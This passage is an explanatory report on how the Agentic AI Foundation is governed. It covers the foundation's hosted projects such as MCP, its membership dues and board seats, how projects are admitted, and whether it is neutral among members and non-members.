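Yue and Nagle found no link between a company's membership of the first governing board and a later rise in its contributions. Microsoft and Amazon had seats but did not increase their contributions, and Nvidia, another founding member, reduced its own. The increase came from chip makers without a seat on the first board. The end of one competitor's control may have mattered more to them than having a vote.

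### Terms that other funds share

Several of PyTorch's terms follow a common pattern. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the directed fund that hosts Kubernetes, also leaves custody of, and final authority over, its money with the Linux Foundation and pays the same 9% and 6% fee. PyTorch's fee and custody terms have not changed since 2022, although its membership classes and voting rules have.

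Dues, board seats and the powers of the technical body differ between funds. The Agentic AI Foundation, for example, has different rules from the PyTorch Foundation for dividing board seats among its members.

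## The Agentic AI Foundation: who decides about shared agent standards

The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) is a directed fund for software and standards that AI agents share. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in several steps, often with outside tools. The Linux Foundation launched the fund on 9 December 2025 with three projects: the Model Context Protocol (MCP) from Anthropic, AGENTS.md from OpenAI, and goose from the payments company Block.

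MCP sets the format of messages between an AI application and an outside tool, such as a calendar or a company database. The tool's owner runs a program called an MCP server, which sends the application a list of what the tool can do. When the model calls the tool, the application sends a request and the server returns the result. Connecting five applications to twenty tools could take 100 separate connectors without a common format, but with MCP it takes 25 implementations, one for each application and each tool.

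Goose is an agent that runs on the user's computer, works with models from different companies and connects to its tools through MCP. AGENTS.md is a convention for a text file that tells coding agents how to work on a software project. OpenAI designed it to accompany the README file that many projects already include for human readers.

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024. A year later, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published servers, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the protocol. These companies' products now depended on a standard that a competitor owned and could change. In the foundation's launch announcement, a vice president of Amazon Web Services (AWS) said a neutral home would let developers "invest confidently" in MCP. Anthropic also stood to gain, because a tool connected to ChatGPT through MCP can also work with Claude.

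### Members and projects

The launch announcement named 49 members. Nalley, who works at AWS and chairs the AAIF's governing board, reported in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (2026) that another 97 had joined by February 2026, which brought the total to 146. The total rose to 190 in May, 247 in August and 305 in October.

The October announcement gave the number of new members that quarter as 60 in one place and 58 in another, as EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026) pointed out. The lower number is consistent with the total membership. Every published total differs by at most one from the running sum of new members, so either hardly any members have left or the AAIF does not subtract those that do.

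The number of projects grew from three to ten over the same period, according to EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four Projects to Reach 10 Hosted Initiatives* (2026).

| Project | What it does | Where it started |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | Connects AI applications to tools and data | Anthropic |
| AGENTS.md | Gives coding agents instructions for a project | OpenAI |
| goose | Runs an agent on the user's computer | Block |
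| Agent2Agent | Lets agents exchange information and tasks | Google |
| agentgateway | Secures traffic between agents, models and tools | Solo.io |
| Agent Router | Routes applications' requests to models and tools | Envoy, an open source networking project |
| Agent Skills | Packages instructions and scripts for particular tasks | Anthropic |
| Open Responses | Gives different companies' models a common request format | OpenAI |
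| OpenEnv | Provides environments for training agents | Hugging Face and Meta |
| OpenSandbox | Runs agents' tasks in isolation from other systems | Alibaba |

At least six of the ten started at companies that are now Platinum members of the AAIF.

### Dues and seats

The Agentic AI Foundation publishes its dues, unlike the Linux Foundation. The table lists the dues for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation. Other companies pay $5,000 to $20,000 more.

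| Class | Annual dues | Governing board | Technical Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | 1 seat per member | 1 seat per member |
| Gold | $200,000 | 1 seat for the whole class | None |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000 | None | None |
| Associate (nonprofits, universities and government bodies) | Free | None | None |

The AAIF allows only eight Platinum members, and the founding members hold all eight places: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The membership page marks the class as "Not Available". The PyTorch Foundation has no such cap.

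In July 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page listed eight people, none of them from Block. Seven came from Platinum companies, including the chair, Nalley, and the treasurer, a Google manager. The eighth was Zhong Wu of Shopify, who has represented the Gold members since January.

Manik Surtani, Block's head of open source at the launch, is now the AAIF's chief technology officer, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Staff* page. He may have held Block's seat, which he would have had to give up to take the job. Public lists still show Block as a Platinum member, and in July the creator of goose still held the company's seat on the Technical Committee.

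That committee reviews new projects. The governing board appointed one person from each Platinum company to it. Its membership still followed that pattern in July, when the Agentic AI Foundation listed a chair from Anthropic and a co-chair from Microsoft. Neither Gold members nor hosted projects as such have a seat on the committee, whereas the PyTorch Foundation gives both groups a place on its Technical Advisory Council.

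Any member can join a working group. These groups draft proposals for the board and the committee but cannot adopt them. The AAIF set up seven in early 2026, on subjects such as security, agent identity and online commerce. Gold members lead several. The AAIF's *Working Groups* page names chairs from Cisco and Shopify.

### What each class pays for its votes

At list prices, the eight Platinum members together pay $2.8 million a year. The 18 Gold members that joined at the launch pay more, $3.6 million, and the 18 that joined in February 2026 pay another $3.6 million.

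The AAIF has announced at least 50 Gold members: 18 at the launch, 18 in February, four in May, at least three in August and seven in October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). If all have stayed, together they pay $10 million a year.

| | Members | Total dues | Board seats | Dues per seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 8 | $2.8 million | 8 | $350,000 |
| Gold | 50 | $10.0 million | 1 | $10.0 million |

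Gold members therefore pay 78% of the dues from these two classes. If each seat carries one vote, Gold members have 11% of the votes on a full board. A Gold company pays 57% of the Platinum price and gets one-fiftieth of a seat. The gap between Gold members' share of dues and their share of votes has widened with every new Gold member, because neither the cap on Platinum members nor the single Gold seat has changed.

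The PyTorch Foundation's rule of one seat for every three Gold members would give 50 Gold members 16 seats, twice as many as the Platinum members have. Silver members pay dues but get no seats. The announcements list at least 162 Silver members, who would add $810,000 a year even if they all paid the lowest rate.

### Who decides the budget

With these sums, the board can plan on at least $13.6 million a year, before subtracting the Linux Foundation's administrative fee and adding any conference income. According to an earlier version of the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page, Platinum companies would have influence over the "strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects".

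The governing board probably controls this money on the same terms as PyTorch's board does. If a simple majority is enough, five of the eight Platinum companies could pass a budget without the Gold representative. Mazin Gilbert, a former engineering director at Google, runs the fund day to day as executive director.

### How MCP changes

MCP's maintainers decide what goes into the protocol. Under rules they adopted in July 2025, anyone can write a Specification Enhancement Proposal, which describes a change and the reasons for it. A maintainer has to sponsor the proposal, and the core maintainers, a smaller group responsible for the whole protocol, accept or reject it. When MCP joined the AAIF, its lead maintainers were the two engineers who had created it at Anthropic, and they could veto the core maintainers' decisions. The move did not change this structure. As at PyTorch, maintainers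 hold their positions as individuals.

MCP Apps, which the project released on 26 January 2026, shows how companies cooperate under these rules. Tools had mostly returned text or data for the model to describe. With MCP Apps, a tool can return a form, chart or dashboard that the user operates inside the conversation. OpenAI had developed its own way to do this, and independent developers had built another, called MCP-UI. Engineers from OpenAI and Anthropic worked with the MCP-UI developers to combine the two. ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Microsoft's code editor added support.

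The joint proposal came out in November 2025, before the AAIF launched, so rivals were able to write a shared standard while Anthropic still owned MCP. This casts doubt on Nalley's claim that MCP's move to the AAIF made the collaboration possible, although the companies may already have been planning the move, and a neutral owner may have made OpenAI more willing to finish the work.

The AAIF's governing board did not need to approve MCP Apps, although some people both sit on the board and maintain MCP. Nick Cooper, who leads OpenAI's work on protocols, represents OpenAI on the board and is a core maintainer of MCP. OpenAI's dues pay for the board seat, but he would remain a maintainer if OpenAI stopped paying.

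Companies also shape the protocol through the problems they bring to it. In July 2026, MCP's maintainers published the protocol's largest revision so far, which removed sessions. Sessions had let a server keep a record of its exchange with an application and rely on it when the next request came. Now each request carries the information the server needs, so any of a company's machines can answer it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* explains that the change helps most where a service runs on many machines. Several Platinum members run such services or rent out the machines for them.

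It is less clear how far the board may set the maintainers' own rules. Nalley wrote that one of the board's early tasks was to establish "the governance structure for the projects under its care". PyTorch's board cannot set its maintainers' rules, though it can remove their lead. Nalley may have meant only that every project should write its rules down.

### How a project gets in

The AAIF's paying members have much more say over which projects it admits. A project's developers first apply on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and then present their work to the Technical Committee. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's instructions for applicants, a project needs votes from more than half of all committee members to pass. On a committee of eight, that means five votes, and an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The governing board then gives final approval. Applicants do not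 have to be members, and a successful application does not earn them a board seat.

Open Responses went through this process in 2026. Companies that offer AI models each have their own format for requests and replies, so a developer who wants to switch between models has to write an adapter for each. On the day the AAIF launched, the software developer Willison (2025) called for a common specification for an older OpenAI format, which other companies had copied in dozens of slightly incompatible versions. OpenAI announced Open Responses the next month, basing it on its newer format. The AAIF announced on 22 October that it had admitted the project.

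Even with its own representative's vote, OpenAI needed votes from four other companies on the committee, and then the board's approval, to have Open Responses admitted. The instructions do not require representatives to abstain on their employer's application. Anthropic, whose employee chaired the committee in July, had Agent Skills admitted in the same batch. The other two projects came from Hugging Face and Alibaba, which have no seat on the committee, so applicants from outside the top membership class can succeed.

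A competitor gives up little by voting to admit a project like Open Responses, because members do not have to use it. If Google or Anthropic kept its own format, some of the market would still ignore Open Responses. But OpenAI gains if developers come to treat a design based on its product as the neutral choice.

At first, a project also had to be in wide use. The board and the committee changed this in 2026 by adding an entry level called Sandbox. Surtani announced the change in *Catch Them Early* (2026), explaining that a foundation with only the old rule "only ever admits work that has already won". A Sandbox project needs working software, a named maintainer, and either some early outside interest or a good argument for why it should exist. The AAIF gives it a legal home and basic infrastructure but no funding or marketing.

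If a project has not applied to move from the Sandbox to the next level, Growth, after a year, the Technical Committee will discuss archiving it. Growth requires that two unrelated organizations use the project in production and that at least two have contributed code over six months. A sponsor on the committee must also accept the project's plan for further growth. As long as only Platinum companies have seats on the committee, every sponsor will work for one of them.

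### Is the AAIF neutral?

Zemlin, Nalley and the member companies all describe the AAIF as neutral. Zemlin said at the launch that open governance would give the projects transparency and stability. Xiaobin Xu, Alibaba's head of development infrastructure, said Alibaba contributed OpenSandbox because he did not want a single company to define the project's future.

Good evidence supports part of this claim. The projects' open source licenses let a dissatisfied company develop its own version. The Technical Committee meets every two weeks, records its meetings and lets anyone watch them, although Nalley doesn't promise the same for the governing board. The published terms give each Platinum company one seat, whereas Meta began with a majority of the votes at the PyTorch Foundation.

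Some of the eight companies have invested in others. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after its October 2025 restructuring, and Amazon and Google have each put billions of dollars into Anthropic. All three investors hold minority stakes, so the Linux Foundation's Control Group rule, which applies only to stakes above 50%, would not group any of them with the company it invested in.

These ties are probably too weak to decide votes alone. If Amazon and Google always sided with Anthropic, the three would still need two more votes to admit a project. Microsoft and OpenAI would need three more. Microsoft has also agreed to invest in Anthropic, and all five companies together would have exactly enough votes, but they compete to sell AI models and cloud computing. An investor may still be reluctant to block a project that would make its stake more valuable. The AAIF's published membership terms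 do not address this conflict of interest.

The stronger objection is that the top class is closed. Alibaba has a Platinum seat at the PyTorch Foundation, but at the AAIF it can only be one of about 50 companies sharing the Gold seat, along with IBM, Oracle, Salesforce and Huawei. The cap keeps the board small enough to work, and the eight top-class members committed their money first. But 18 Gold members joined on the same day, and the AAIF could keep a small board while letting members compete for some of the eight seats.

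Users and the public have no seat of their own. Mozilla and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency that develops technical standards, joined in 2026 as Associates, who cannot vote. The Gates Foundation joined as a Gold member, and the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes the Gates Foundation* presented this as a way to spread the benefits of agents around the world. The Gates Foundation has the same small share of one seat as any software company in its class. Garrett's 2016 complaint about the Linux Foundation, that paying companies choose who speaks for the community, applies more strongly to the AAIF, because its published board list has no community representative.

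The Agentic AI Foundation defends giving more influence to those who pay. In an article about membership benefits, it argued that it becomes more credible when members "have real channels to lead and be heard". That may be true for the paying companies. The arrangement is fairly neutral among the eight largest backers, but much less neutral between them and everyone else.

### What the AAIF does not govern

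The AAIF's board and committees have no authority over how members train, test or release their AI models. OpenEnv offers software for training agents, but each company decides whether to use it and what to train for. One working group deals with governance, risk and regulation, but its proposals do not bind members.

The same limit applies to security. Nalley described how attackers could exploit MCP to trick users into granting access to their data, because the protocol connects applications and servers that have had no previous contact. The maintainers can specify a safer way for an application to identify itself, but the companies that build the applications decide whether to adopt it. Those companies also decide which tools to connect and whether a model may send an email or make a payment without asking the user first.
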